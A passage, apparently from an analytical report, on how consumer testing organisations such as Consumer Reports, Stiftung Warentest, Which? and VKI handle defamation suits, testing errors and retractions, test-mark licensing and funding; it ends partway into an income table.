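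Suzuki alleged that Consumers Union had rigged the test. In a statement carried by The Auto Channel (2002), the company said that the Samurai had gone through the standard course 37 times without tipping, and that the testers had then changed the course. *Suzuki case exposes vulnerability of reviews* (Tannenbaum, 2003) describes further evidence from Consumers Union's own videotapes. On one tape, an employee allegedly told a driver, "If you can't find someone to roll this car, I will." Onlookers appeared to cheer when the car tipped. Suzuki said Consumers Union had rigged the test because it needed a sensational story to help pay for its new $30 million offices.

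The magazine had told its readers about the change to the test course in an article of some 6,500 words. It explained that the Samurai had done well on the standard course but much worse than its competitors on the modified one. It also reported a reason to suspect the car, which had "flopped over on its side" at low speed while staff were running it in. The employee heard on the tape may therefore have already thought the car dangerous and wanted to demonstrate it, or may have wanted a particular result whatever the car did.

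In May 2000 Judge Alicemarie Stotler dismissed the case without a trial because she found that Suzuki lacked the evidence to justify one. Two of three appeal judges reversed her decision in June 2002, finding it "plausible" that Consumers Union had rigged the test for financial gain and that a jury should decide. The Washington Legal Foundation's *Suzuki Motors Corp. v. Consumers Union* describes the ruling as a victory for businesses' right to protect their good names from false reports. The third judge, Warren Ferguson, warned that under this reasoning any deficiency in a consumer group's test could become grounds for a lawsuit, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press.

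Consumers Union asked the full U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, and in May 2003 the court refused (*Suzuki Motor Corp. v. Consumers Union of U.S.*, 2003). Judge Alex Kozinski dissented, joined by ten colleagues. He argued that a review that openly explains its methods could not be malicious in the constitutional sense, and that letting such a case go to trial would mean "the death of consumer ratings".

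Kozinski's better argument was that judges should review the evidence as strictly before trial as they do after a verdict. Under *Bose*, they must overturn a verdict against a publisher if the proof of actual malice is not clear and convincing. If they can see before trial that the proof will fall short, holding the trial only wastes money. The majority would not apply the stricter review at that stage, so a publisher certain to win in the end could still have to pay for a trial. Kozinski also wrote that a reviewer's dislike of a product makes it slightly more likely that he lied about it, but does not prove that he did.

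Consumers Union's lawyer, Michael Pollet, told Tannenbaum that the organisation had spent $5 million to $6 million on the case by the summer of 2003. That is roughly what it later spent on test cars over two and a half to three years. In November 2003 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, which cleared the way for a trial.

The two sides settled in July 2004, after eight years. Consumers Union paid no money and made no retraction, but it joined Suzuki in a statement that readers might have "misconstrued and misunderstood" the word "easily". According to the statement, the magazine had meant severe turns in certain tests and never intended to suggest that the car rolled over easily in routine driving. Consumers Union also promised not to mention the tests or the lawsuit in advertising or fundraising, though it could still write about them in the magazine.

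Suzuki called the clarification "a huge issue for us". Richard Samp of the Washington Legal Foundation, which had backed the company, told the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press that plaintiffs in such cases often want a public statement that restores their reputation more than money. By that measure Suzuki gained something, but it had stopped selling the Samurai in 1995, so the clarification of one adverb came too late to help sell the car.

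### Isuzu, a light bulb and an air cleaner

Isuzu, another Japanese carmaker, did get its case to a jury. It sued after Consumers Union gave its Trooper the same "Not Acceptable" rating in 1996 for a tendency to tip in sharp turns. In April 2000 a federal jury found that some of the magazine's statements were false but awarded Isuzu no damages. Consumers Union still had to pay for a full trial.

The light bulb distributor Lights of America sued Consumers Union over an article that said its compact fluorescent bulbs "consistently fell short of their rated life". According to Tannenbaum, a California appeal court rejected the claim in 2002 because Consumers Union had described how it tested the bulbs and had made no false statement. Publishing its method protected Consumers Union in this case, as Kozinski thought it should have in the Suzuki case.

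Sharper Image, a retailer, sued in September 2003 after the magazine called its Ionic Breeze air cleaner "ineffective". The company claimed that the tests were unfair and unsuited to its technology. Consumers Union relied on California's anti-SLAPP law (for "strategic lawsuit against public participation"), which is aimed at lawsuits that chill public debate. The law lets a defendant demand an early ruling in a case about speech on a public issue. The plaintiff must then show a realistic chance of winning, and if it cannot, it normally pays the defendant's legal fees.

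A federal judge dismissed the suit in November 2004, after 14 months, and Sharper Image had to pay towards Consumers Union's defence. This was a far better outcome for Consumers Union than either car case. Sharper Image had to show early on that it had a case, and risked paying the other side's legal costs if it failed, whereas Suzuki's lawyers could spend years gathering evidence to show that a trial was worthwhile.

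### The German rule and Ritter Sport

German courts judge a disputed rating by how the tester worked. The Federal Court of Justice, the highest court for civil cases, set the rule in December 1975, in a dispute between a maker of ski bindings and Stiftung Warentest. The tester must be neutral and competent, and must make an honest effort to reach an accurate result, though the result does not have to be objectively correct. A tester that meets these conditions has wide discretion over which products to compare, how to test them and how to grade the results. A manufacturer can still win if it shows that the tester distorted the result deliberately, or used methods or drew conclusions that nobody could reasonably defend.

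This gives legal weight to much of Stiftung Warentest's ordinary procedure. The specialist panel helps show competence, the ban on advertising helps show neutrality, and sending each supplier its measurements before publication is evidence of an honest effort to be accurate.

The discretion covers judgements more readily than statements of fact, and Stiftung Warentest lost to Ritter Sport over a statement of fact. In late 2013 the foundation graded the company's whole-nut chocolate "unsatisfactory". The label promised natural flavouring, but the foundation maintained that the vanilla-like flavouring piperonal came from a chemical process. Its laboratory had found piperonal in the chocolate, but the foundation had only inferred how it was made.

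Courts in Munich ruled for Ritter Sport in January 2014 and again, on appeal, that September. The courts found that readers would take the article to mean that the foundation had proved the label false, which it had not. The foundation could decide how severely to grade a product for a false label, but it needed proof that the label was false.

Ritter Sport won in less than a year because it asked the courts to stop a statement and did not have to prove anyone's state of mind. Under the actual malice test it would probably have lost, since the foundation seems to have believed its own inference. The German rule might also have helped Bose and Suzuki. Bose could have questioned the neutrality of an engineer who had his own loudspeaker patent, and Suzuki could have used the videotapes to argue that the testers were not making an honest effort to be accurate. Both could still have lost, because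 a German court could have found that the tester's discretion covered one loose phrase about Bose's speakers, or a harder course for Suzuki's vehicle that every competing vehicle also had to drive.

The two countries also divide legal costs differently. In Germany the loser normally pays both sides' costs, at rates linked to the amount in dispute, so a tester that wins recovers much of its money. In the United States each side usually pays its own lawyers, unless a law such as California's provides otherwise. Consumers Union could therefore avoid paying damages over the Samurai report and still lose millions in legal costs.

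The German approach helps readers because a court can quickly stop a false statement, even one the tester made in good faith. The American approach leaves it to testers to correct honest errors, but protects them from ruinous damages. The German rule would be harder on testers if manufacturers regularly won large sums as well as injunctions, and the smoke-alarm maker Pyrexx has since sought damages from Stiftung Warentest.

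Britain's best-known lawsuit over a product review is Tesla's against the BBC. Tesla sued in 2011 over a *Top Gear* episode that showed its electric Roadster apparently running out of charge, and the Court of Appeal ended the case in 2013. In England and Wales, the Defamation Act 2013 now requires a company suing for defamation to show that the statement caused, or is likely to cause, serious financial loss. The Act also protects honest opinion if the publisher indicates what the opinion is based on. Which? publishes its test methods, so it should meet this condition more easily than a reviewer who publishes only a verdict.

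### Whether lawsuits silence testers

The lawsuits do not seem to have deterred Consumers Union itself. Pollet said the cost of the Suzuki case had not changed its approach, and the magazine did criticise the Ionic Breeze while that case was pending, which led to another lawsuit. After the settlement, Consumers Union's president, Jim Guest, said it had never lost or paid damages in a product-defamation case in 68 years. Kozinski's prediction has not come true. More than two decades after the court refused the rehearing, Consumer Reports still publishes ratings that cause car models to lose their recommendations.

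Most of the evidence that lawsuits deter criticism consists of predictions by people with a stake in the matter. Media companies told the Supreme Court that "virtually any product evaluation is at risk", according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. Ronald Collins, a free-speech scholar, told the Los Angeles Times after the Suzuki settlement that the media "still must think twice" about such stories because of the time and cost of litigation. Neither named a review that a publisher had dropped. Examples would be hard to find, because a magazine has no reason to announce that it dropped a critical article.

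The cost of a lawsuit is more likely to deter small testers than large ones. A $5 million defence would cost a tester with five million subscribers $1 per subscriber. It would cost a tester with 10,000 subscribers, about the size of the smaller ICRT members, $500 per subscriber, many times what most people pay for a magazine. A large tester can build up reserves for such a bill, but a small one would probably have to settle or close, even if it was sure that its test was right.

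The legal bill can also matter more than the damages. Consumers Union had already spent $5 million to $6 million on its case. Even if it expected to pay the full $60 million if it lost, the expected damages would have exceeded that bill only if its chance of losing was above about 8% to 10%. A manufacturer with a weak case can therefore still put pressure on a tester if it can afford its own lawyers. A law that ends weak cases early and makes the plaintiff pay removes most of that pressure.

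Lawsuits can also make testers more careful. Consumers Union could have avoided its trouble with Bose by writing "along the wall", and Stiftung Warentest could have avoided the Ritter Sport case by reporting only what its laboratory had found. A tester can guard against such mistakes with little extra work by having someone compare each sentence with the test records before publication. It is harder to decide whether to film tests. The Samurai videotapes gave Suzuki its most damaging quotations, but a tester without recordings would find it harder to prove that it had run an honest test.

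## Errors, retests and retractions

Checking each sentence against the test records would have helped in the Bose and Ritter Sport cases, but it can't catch errors in the records. Consumer Reports had such errors in its 2007 test of infant car seats, as did Stiftung Warentest in its 2020 test of smoke detectors. In both cases an outside laboratory departed from the intended test, and the organisation published a severe verdict. Consumer Reports withdrew its report after two weeks, while Stiftung Warentest took more than three years.

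### What manufacturers see before publication

Before publication, manufacturers can challenge Stiftung Warentest's measurements of their products but not the grade, which they have not yet seen. The foundation also says it usually confirms a bad result on several units.

A Munich judgment published by Gesetze Bayern (2023), the Bavarian state's legal database, shows how much contact a tester can have with manufacturers. The tester, whose name the database removed, was comparing rear-mounted bicycle racks for cars. It sent out a test programme in May 2020, met the makers of the chosen racks, then sent them a revised programme dated 26 June. After the tests, it gave one maker a spreadsheet. The tester graded that maker's rack "unsatisfactory", and the company sued.

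The court dismissed the claim in January 2023. According to the headnote in LG München I (2023), the court required the same neutrality, competence and honest effort as the ski-binding ruling of 1975. The meeting and the revised programme probably helped the tester show that it had met those conditions.

Consumer Reports briefs manufacturers on its methods, but the outside scrutiny that exposed its car-seat error came only after publication.

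### The infant car seats

In 2007 infant car seats sold in the United States had to protect a child in a 30 mph frontal crash. The government tested most new cars at higher speeds, 35 mph from the front and 38 mph from the side, and Consumer Reports (2007) set out to test 12 infant seats at those speeds. On 4 January it reported that ten had failed. Some had twisted violently or flown off their bases, and one had thrown a test dummy 30 feet across the laboratory. Two did so badly that the magazine called on the government to recall them, according to the public broadcaster KPBS (2007).

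The side crashes had been far too violent. The laboratory strapped each seat to a bench on a sled and accelerated the sled to imitate a car hit from the side. A struck car does not reach the speed of the car that hits it. If a car travelling at 38 mph hits a stationary car of the same weight and the two move off together, they share the momentum and travel at 38 / 2 = 19 mph. Adrian Lund, who ran the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded crash-testing body, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2007) that the sled should have reached about 18 or 19 mph. The laboratory accelerated it to about twice that speed.

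By the same arithmetic, a sled speed of 36 to 38 mph corresponds to a blow from a car travelling at 72 to 76 mph. This fits the estimate of 70 to 80 mph given by Nicole Nason, head of the federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). It seems that someone set the sled to the speed of the striking car instead of the speed of the struck car. Doubling the speed quadruples the energy, and Nason found it "extremely impressive that any of the seats held together".

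Consumer Reports received new information on a Tuesday night and Wednesday, and withdrew its car seat report that Thursday, 18 January, according to its statement in The Auto Channel's *OOPS!!!!!* (2007). It had published the report 14 days earlier. Claims Journal's *Even Consumer Reports Fallible As Retraction on Car Seats Shows* (2007) reports that the magazine told its 6.3 million print and online readers to disregard the findings, and research on auction prices suggests that buyers did.

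The organisation withdrew the whole report, although only the side crashes were in doubt. Marco (2007) noted on the blog Consumerist that it still wanted a recall of the Evenflo Discovery, which it said had failed the federal frontal standard, and of the Eddie Bauer Comfort, which it said parents could not install properly. Neither objection depended on the speed of the side crash.

Consumer Reports had made mistakes before. It had mismeasured the ingredients of dog food, and in 2006 it got the depreciation of hybrid cars wrong. But according to Consumerist, this was the first time it had retracted an article. Its president, Jim Guest, emailed all subscribers to explain and apologise.

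The organisation later returned to the higher frontal speed with a more realistic test. Consumer Reports' *new test methodology for evaluating infant child car seats* (2014) describes a frontal crash at 35 mph instead of 30, on a bench with the size, shape and stiffness of an average back seat. A surface in front of the child represents the front seatback, so testers can see whether the child's head hits it. Consumer Reports published the full protocol with ratings for 34 seats. An outside engineer could therefore check the set-up, including the speed, which was the figure at issue in 2007.

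### The Pyrexx smoke detector

Stiftung Warentest tested 17 smoke detectors in late 2020 and published the results in the January 2021 issue of its magazine. It rated 13 "good". The Pyrexx PX-1, made in Berlin, was the only one graded "unsatisfactory" (5.0), because it supposedly sounded the alarm too late.

The foundation had hired an outside laboratory to light test fires under the European standard EN 14604 and time the alarms. Three of the four Pyrexx units did not respond in time, according to *Stiftung Warentest haftet für unrichtige Testergebnisse*, an account by the German legal publisher Haufe. That looks like strong evidence, because if 5% of the detectors leaving the factory were faulty, the chance of at least three in four failing would be about 1 in 2,000.

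But testing more units guards only against a bad unit, and here the test fires were at fault, so even forty units would have failed in the same way. The standard sets a band within which each test fire must stay, and the laboratory had gone below it. The laboratory was following an internal instruction that departed from the foundation's programme, and it did not tell the foundation. The mobiFlip article *Stiftung Warentest haftet laut OLG Frankfurt für fehlerhaften Test* reports that the fires for the Pyrexx detector produced too little smoke, and that a court-appointed expert confirmed the detector could not have sensed it.

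When Pyrexx received its measurements, before publication, it objected and sent the foundation results from other accredited laboratories, in which every unit met the standard. According to Haufe, the foundation asked the laboratory that had run the test, which declared its results valid and did not repeat the test. But *Stiftung Warentest haftet für Folgen von fehlerhaftem Test*, a dpa-AFX news agency report, says the appeal court criticised the foundation for not even asking how the discrepancy had arisen. Both accounts could be true if the foundation asked only whether the laboratory stood by its figures, but either way nobody checked the test fire.

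Pyrexx says its business collapsed and one in three employees lost their jobs. It sued, and during the case the foundation learned that the laboratory had departed from the standard. The foundation agreed to stop publishing the grade and withdrew it in 2024, with a notice in its magazine and a personal apology to the company. In February 2024 it promised a new test of smoke detectors soon, but had not published one by April 2026.

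### Two rulings on who pays

Pyrexx also sought €7.7 million for lost business, a sum an expert had calculated. In March 2025 the Frankfurt regional court ruled that the foundation owed damages, but left the amount to be decided later. It held the foundation liable for the laboratory's mistake even without any fault of its own.

The foundation appealed, warning that independent comparative testing might become impossible because the risk of answering for every laboratory's errors was "simply too great". As a rough illustration, if each of the 133 product tests in a year like 2023 carried a 1 in 1,000 chance of a hidden laboratory error that cost €7.7 million, the expected cost would be about €1 million a year. The foundation's own staff could not eliminate that risk entirely, however careful they were.

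The higher regional court in Frankfurt decided the appeal on 23 April 2026 (case 16 U 38/25). It upheld the claim for damages but rejected the regional court's reasoning on the laboratory, according to *Stiftung Warentest haftet für Folgen von fehlerhaftem Test* in the Berlin newspaper taz. The foundation is liable only for its own breach of duty in failing to take the objection seriously. The presiding judge, Peter Bub, said that Pyrexx's contrary results should have alerted those responsible.

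The court's decision was not yet final when announced, but the foundation said it accepted the decision and must answer for its own breach. It called the €7.7 million unrealistic. The regional court must now set the amount, and no figure had become public by October 2026.

The foundation had paid three times before, though never nearly as much. In 1985 the Federal Court of Justice held it liable over a price comparison of supermarkets. The foundation had not noticed that separate chains were trading under the name Globus, so it judged them together and made a cheap chain look expensive. It paid a low five-figure sum, the largest of the three payments. The other two, in 1995 and 2002, were court settlements. The foundation first told reporters that all three payments had been voluntary, then corrected itself.

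The appeal ruling gives a tester a good reason to investigate objections, because careful work now protects it. The ruling is less favourable to a manufacturer when the tester was careful but its laboratory made a mistake. The manufacturer would then have to pursue the laboratory, whose name the foundation keeps secret so that suppliers cannot influence it. mobiFlip expects that more of the liability may shift to laboratories and that some specialised ones may stop taking this work.

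### What would have caught the errors

In both cases the error was in a test condition that a laboratory can record. Nason said that the speed of the car-seat crashes was apparent from Consumer Reports' own data. A tester could therefore ask for the sled speed or smoke density of every run, compare it with the programme before anyone grades a product, and discard any run outside the limits. This check costs little, but it works only if the limits are right. If the programme itself had called for 38 mph on the sled, the runs would have passed. The car-seat test also needed someone who knew crash physics to review the design, or at least to question such bad results.

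When a manufacturer objects with measurements from an accredited laboratory, the tester can withhold that one grade, publish the others, and have the disputed product retested at a different laboratory, since the first may repeat its mistake. If the retest costs €20,000 and a wrong grade would cost €7.7 million in damages, the retest is worth paying for when the chance that the manufacturer is right exceeds 0.26%. Even if the court awards only a tenth of the claim, the threshold is 2.6%, and few objections backed by independent measurements can be that unlikely to be right.

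ADAC (2026) seems to have learned from the case. In October 2026 it published a test of 12 smoke detectors, and the only one to fail was again a Pyrexx, though a different model from the PX-1. ADAC tested six units of that model in the presence of an independent expert. The expert matters more than the number of units, because an observer can see whether the test fire is set up correctly.

Manufacturers will complain only about errors that hurt them. If a test fire produces too much smoke, a slow smoke detector could be rated "good". Its maker would have no reason to report the error, though it is more dangerous for buyers than an undeserved bad grade. Testers that wait for objections will raise grades that are too low but miss those that are too high. To find the latter, a tester has to retest some of the products it rated well, perhaps a random few each year and always in another laboratory.

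Each month of delay in retracting a false grade gives it more time to do harm. If Pyrexx's claimed loss had built up evenly over three years, it would have come to about €7,000 a day, and a retraction after two weeks would have kept it below €100,000. The real loss was probably less even, since shops and landlords react soon after a bad grade appears and may not come back after a correction.

### How the three organisations differ

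In practice, Consumer Reports follows a fairly clear rule, whether or not it has written it down. It withdraws an article if the test did not measure what the article claimed, as with the car seats. If the measurement was sound but the product then changed, as with the MacBook Pro and the Tesla Model 3, it publishes a new result, keeps the old one as a record and links the two. American law protects honest mistakes, so this openness carries little legal risk.

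Stiftung Warentest has the better safeguard before publication, but it was much slower to correct its error. German law may have contributed. A tester that admits a mistake early limits the damage, but also gives the manufacturer evidence for a claim. The foundation accepted the demand to stop publishing the grade, without conceding that it had a legal duty to do so, and continued to contest the claim for money. It says it changed its procedures and its work with laboratories in 2024 to notice such departures earlier, but it has not explained the changes in enough detail for outsiders to judge them.

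Which? has published many of its weights and thresholds, so a manufacturer can at least identify the measurement that kept its product from becoming a Best Buy. English law gives Which? a reason to settle mistakes quickly. Under the Defamation Act 1996, a publisher can offer a correction, an apology and compensation. If the company refuses a proper offer, the offer is normally a defence, unless the publisher knew or had reason to believe that the statement was false. A tester that already had contrary laboratory reports when it published a bad grade might find that defence harder to use.

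## Licensing test results for use in advertising

A tester can correct a grade on its own website within a day, but not on boxes that a manufacturer has already printed. Testers therefore try to control which products manufacturers advertise with their results, and for how long. They can forbid such advertising, as Consumer Reports long did, or sell permission through a test-mark licence, as Which?, Stiftung Warentest and the Austrian tester VKI do. A licence gives the tester more control, but the income from it depends on awarding good grades.

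### The American ban and the Regina case

In 1983 Consumer Reports, then called Consumers Union, went to court over television adverts for Regina vacuum cleaners. The adverts quoted the magazine's praise for one model and added that Consumer Reports did not endorse products. A trial judge blocked them, but a federal appeals court in New York lifted the order because it thought the adverts were probably fair use, which in American copyright law means limited use of a work without permission.

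The adverts used only a few words from a long article, and those words gave shoppers useful facts. The adverts were unlikely to make anyone skip the magazine. Consumers Union mainly worried that viewers would think its approval was for sale, but copyright protects the market for an article, not its publisher's reputation for independence.

A ban that rests on copyright is therefore weak. A company can quote a good rating briefly and truthfully, as AI developers do with test scores, and the tester gets neither control nor money. Some manufacturers now advertise with a "CR Recommended" mark, apparently under a paid licence, so Consumer Reports seems to have softened its ban since then.

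German testers have more control because their labels are trade marks. In a case about the label of ÖKO-TEST, a German product-testing magazine, the Federal Court of Justice held that the magazine's interest in preventing misuse outweighed dealers' interest in citing good results, according to Taylor Wessing's *No advertising without license rules the German Federal Court of Justice* (2020). The law firm concludes that companies may use the well-known labels only after signing a licence. The American case concerned quoted words rather than a label, so the two courts answered slightly different questions.

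### Who can get a licence, and for how long

Until 2013, companies could use Stiftung Warentest's logos without a contract. Some advertised with outdated results, and others put the logo on products the foundation had never tested. The foundation charged only a €500 handling fee, according to *Warentest Siegel wird härter und teurer* in the marketing trade magazine W&V. From 1 July 2013, it charged €7,000 for print or online campaigns and €15,000 for television or cinema, for up to two years' use.

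The foundation handed the licensing to RAL, a non-profit company in Bonn best known for its numbered colour standards. RAL set up a separate business for the work in June 2013, and now also issues licences for the German government's Green Button textile label. RAL (2026) reports that it runs the whole procedure online and checks applicants against criteria fixed in advance. Private individuals cannot apply under its general contract terms, the *Allgemeine Vertragsbedingungen* (2020). Each licence covers one product or service whose result the foundation has already published.

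By 2023 the cheapest licence cost €11,300 for a year and covered use on the product, in shops, in printed advertising and on the internet. The most expensive cost €65,200 for three years and added television and cinema. Most licences run for one or two years, and the foundation allows three only in exceptional cases.

VKI publishes more detailed terms, the *Allgemeine Lizenzvertragsbestimmungen* (2026), under which any interested company can apply for a licence. Licensees must reproduce the mark unaltered and, in print, at least 3 centimetres square. The mark has space for the product, the verdict, and the issue and year of the test. VKI assigns each mark a licence number that identifies the product.

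The licence year starts when VKI first publishes the result, not when the company signs. A company that applies six months later pays the full fee for the remaining six months. This keeps old results out of adverts and gives companies a reason to apply quickly. VKI can renew the licence once, for another year at 80% of the current price. Licensees then have six months after the licence ends to sell products made during its term, so a shopper may still see a test mark two and a half years after the result was published.

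VKI sells separate marks for labelling and taste checks, and can renew these marks for up to four more years. A labelling mark lapses if the company changes the packaging, and a taste mark lapses if the company changes the ingredients list. Any licence ends early if the company changes something VKI tested or if a new test produces a different grade.

A company must stop using VKI's "good and cheap" mark if it raises the price per 100 grams or millilitres above the level VKI recorded. It must also remove the mark from any stock it still controls, with no six-month period to sell the rest. Without this rule, a company could use the mark to attract buyers and then charge them more.

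VKI's price list has risen every year:

| VKI price list | One channel | All five channels | One channel, small firms | All five, small firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | €1,500 | €6,000 | €1,000 | €4,000 |
| July 2025 | €1,600 | €6,400 | €1,100 | €4,400 |
| January 2026 | €1,650 | €6,600 | €1,150 | €4,600 |

The five channels are print, packaging, points of sale, television and the web. VKI's *Preisliste Testplakette* (2024) and VKI (2025) both count a firm as small if its balance sheet total is at most €43 million. Small firms still pay about 30% less than larger firms, but their prices rose 15% over the period, while prices for larger firms rose 10%.

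The *Annual Report and Financial Statements of the Consumers’ Association* (2025) describes a similar arrangement at Which? but doesn't give prices. Businesses whose products earn an endorsement such as Best Buy can pay to use the Which? name to promote them. Which? says it has adopted principles to keep its commercial partnerships "consumer-first, independent and transparent".

### Catching misuse

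RAL checks for misuse of Stiftung Warentest's logos several times a year. In 2023 it checked 85,000 flyers and retailers' brochures, 160 daily newspapers, 468 magazines, 19 television channels, about 30 online shops and more than 50 physical shops. It objected to advertising in 450 cases, down from 480 the year before. Shoppers can enter a licence number on RAL's website or in an app to see which product and period it covers.

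According to bevh, the German e-commerce association, a licensee that breaks its contract has not necessarily broken unfair competition law. RAL therefore needs the contract to act against, for example, a company that uses an accurate result for a month too long. If an advert misleads shoppers, competitors can sue too. A licence does not prevent disputes over whether the result was sound. The mattress seller bett1.de sued the foundation because it believed a rival's mattress had been named "test winner" without a complete test. A Berlin court dismissed the claim in July 2021, but the appeal was still undecided at the end of 2023.

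Misuse is harder to detect when a company sells almost the same product under several names. Taylor Wessing warns that a company may use a test result to advertise only the product tested, not a nearly identical one. VKI will extend a licence to untested products with the same construction or recipe, but the company is responsible for ensuring that they are the same. VKI can demand data sheets but does not have to check anything itself, and it can cancel the licence immediately if the products differ. This works for a biscuit sold in two package sizes but is riskier for electronics, where two models can have the same data sheet and different components.

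The foundation also retests some licensed products to check whether they have changed. Each year it aims to retest about one product for every ten contracts it signs. In 2023 it retested 72, and none had changed in a way that mattered, though one product had lost its licence the year before. If the foundation picked the 72 at random, there would be about a 5% chance (0.96⁷²) of finding no changed products even if 4% of licensed products had changed. With 545 contracts, that would be about 22 products. The retests are therefore good evidence that most companies do not make a product worse after it gets a good grade, but they could miss a few that do.

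### How much a tester gains from good grades

A company has no reason to pay €11,300 to advertise that its vacuum cleaner was rated "sufficient". VKI sells 13 marks, all for test winners or for "good" and "very good" results. A tester that licenses its results therefore earns more when it gives more good grades.

Stiftung Warentest earned €5.74 million from licences in 2023, about 9% of its income, and signed 545 contracts. In 2022 it earned €6.01 million and signed 627. The 2023 income averages about €10,500 per contract signed, which is less than the price of the cheapest licence. This may be because RAL keeps part of each fee, or because some of the income comes from older contracts at lower prices.

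The foundation ran 205 tests of products and services in 2023 and sold about 2.7 licences per test. Suppose a typical test compares 20 products, eight are rated "good" or better, and the makers of a third of those eight buy a licence. If slightly more lenient grading made three more products "good", the foundation would sell one more licence per test, which would bring in about €2.2 million a year.

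More lenient grading could also lose it readers, who paid €50.2 million that year for its magazines, website and books. Losing one reader in 23 would cancel the gain. The mark would also lose its value to advertisers if most products carried it. But licence money arrives within months of a test, while readers might take years to notice the change in grading. A tester short of cash might therefore be tempted to grade more leniently even if doing so would hurt it in the long run.

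### Choosing tests that sell licences

A tester can also sell more licences without changing any grades, by choosing products whose makers like to advertise with them. In 2023 household and garden products accounted for 37% of the foundation's licences, insurance for 20% and multimedia for 15%. Comparing these shares with the number of tests in each field gives a rough idea of where the money is:

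| Field | Tests in 2023 | Licences in 2023 | Licences per test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household and garden | 33 | about 202 | 6.1 |
| Insurance | 17 | 109 | 6.4 |
| Multimedia | 61 | about 82 | 1.3 |

The foundation ran more multimedia tests than household and insurance tests combined, although each multimedia test sold far fewer licences. A tester guided by licence income would have favoured household and insurance tests. The comparison is imprecise because some licences were for tests from earlier years, and the foundation's "house and energy" test category may not exactly match the licence category. Sharing tests through ICRT also makes multimedia tests cheaper. But the difference is more than fourfold, so these factors are unlikely to explain all of it.

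The foundation also publishes tests in which few products do well. In 2023 it rated only three of ten rotary lawnmowers "good" and could recommend only two exercise bikes, both with reservations. The year before, no cross-trainer impressed it. It recommended just 24 of 110 breakfast cereals and similar products. These examples come from its own annual report, so they show that it still publishes bad results, but not how often.

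### How well the safeguards work

Testers that sell licences use three main safeguards, and each protects against a different kind of favour.

With a fixed fee, the tester earns no more if the product sells well. VKI also charges the same for "good" as for "test winner", so it gains nothing by raising a "good" product to "very good". But an average product brings in no fee, so VKI could gain by raising it to "good". The financial incentive is therefore strongest at that boundary, where a small change in a weight or a knockout rule can decide the grade. Setting the weights before the measurements begin would help here too.

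Licensing results only after publication makes it hard to sell an individual grade, because the verdict is already in print when the company applies. The rule protects less well against bias when the tester examines a company's products again every few years. The tester could favour brands that had bought licences before, though it would have no guarantee that they would buy again.

Stiftung Warentest has the clearest separation between the people who grade products and those who sell licences, because RAL deals with the companies. VKI seems to handle its own licences, and at Which? the trading company that sells subscriptions also receives the endorsement fees. Separating the staff makes it less likely that a salesperson will pressure a tester about one product, but it does little to stop a gradual shift in standards, because managers still see the total licence income and set the testing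 budget.

A tester can also lose licence income when a retest finds that a good product has got worse. If VKI lowers a product's grade while a company holds a licence, it ends the licence and refunds the fee for each full quarter left. For a €6,600 licence that ends after five months, the refund would be €3,300. The sum is small, and VKI deserves credit for putting the refund in the contract.

The most direct way to check the safeguards would be to compare grades from before and after licensing began in July 2013, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison for Stiftung Warentest. If 40% of products earned "good" or better before licensing and 45% afterwards, a researcher would need about 1,500 products from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise, and more if products in the same test tended to get similar grades. A sample that size is feasible, since the foundation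 examined about 4,000 products in 2023 outside finance, insurance and legal matters, although not all of them received an overall grade.

The researcher would also have to separate lenient grading from real improvements in the products. ICRT's joint tests could help, because several members grade the same laboratory measurements. If members that sell licences gave the same cameras higher grades than other members did, but only after licensing began, that would be good evidence that the money had influenced them. If all members' grades rose together, better cameras would be the more likely reason.

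### What shoppers get from the marks

Licensing pays for checks that a tester would otherwise fund from subscriptions. The 450 objections in 2023 show that companies still misuse the logos under a paid system, but someone now checks for misuse regularly. Before 2013 the foundation had no contracts to enforce, and honest companies had no advantage over those that made claims about products it had never tested.

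The marks also reach people who never buy the magazine. An issue of *test* has about 2.7 million readers, or 3.9% of Germans, but a November 2023 survey by the polling company infratest dimap found that 96% know the foundation and 74% trust its work greatly or very greatly. A shopper who has never read a test can therefore recognise the mark on a packet. Non-subscribers also hear of the foundation through the news, and it counted about 30,000 print and online articles about its work in 2023. These articles can report bad results, which the marks on packaging never show.

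Shoppers can also misread the marks because companies decide whether to buy them. The best product in a test may have no mark, while the fourth-best, also rated "good", displays one. A fee of €11,300 for a year adds 11 cents to the cost of each unit for a company that sells 100,000, but €5.65 for one that sells 2,000. A missing mark is therefore weak evidence that a product is bad, especially if its maker is small. VKI's discount for small firms reduces this bias a little. A tester could reduce it further by charging according to the number of units sold, but its income would then depend on sales of the products it had recommended.

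## How the testers pay for themselves

Companies pay for test marks, but readers still provide most of the money for testing, and fewer of them subscribe each year. Losing subscribers hurts a tester more than it hurts most businesses because the tester's costs barely fall. If it loses a tenth of its readers, it still has to test the same washing machines.

Stiftung Warentest spent €60.7 million in 2023 and carried out 348 investigations, from full product tests to market surveys. That is about €175,000 per investigation, of which only about €21,000 went on direct costs such as laboratory work. Half of all spending went on staff. Printing and distribution cost €10.6 million and are the only large costs that fall when readership falls.

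Which? spends far more on selling than on testing. In the year to June 2025, it tested 3,390 products and spent £11.7 million on consumer research. That is at most about £3,500 per product, since the sum also covers investigations that involve no product test. The group's trading costs were £63.3 million, three quarters of all its spending.

### Many readers, few payers

Most people who use a test result have not paid for it. Each copy of *test* sold has roughly nine readers, because families, friends and libraries pass copies on. Which? has nearly 18 million users across its website and social media accounts but 500,063 members, or one for every 36 users.

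The testers also give results away on purpose. In 2023 the German news agency dpa sent out more than 140 reports on Stiftung Warentest's tests, and the foundation estimates that about 2,300 television and 3,500 radio items covered its work that year. It supplied journalists with photographs and unedited film, and its staff gave 820 broadcast interviews. This coverage informs the public, which is the foundation's purpose, and advertises its magazine, but it often tells shoppers the one thing they wanted to know, so they have less reason to buy it. Copyright does little to stop others from repeating which product won, as the Regina case showed.

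Even people willing to pay rarely need a test for long. A household that buys a washing machine once in ten years can subscribe, read one article and cancel. In 2023 *test* gained 31,412 new subscribers, yet its average number of print subscribers fell by 18,980 to 289,962, so about 50,000, or roughly one in six, must have left. Stiftung Warentest spent €3.2 million on marketing that year and gained about 87,000 subscribers across its two magazines and website, or about €37 per new subscriber.

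### Income by source

The table compares Which?'s income in the year to June 2025 with Stiftung Warentest's in 2023. The figure for Which?'s income from readers is an estimate, equal to its trading income minus the £21 million it earned from sources other than subscriptions.

| Source | Which? | Share | Stiftung Warentest | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
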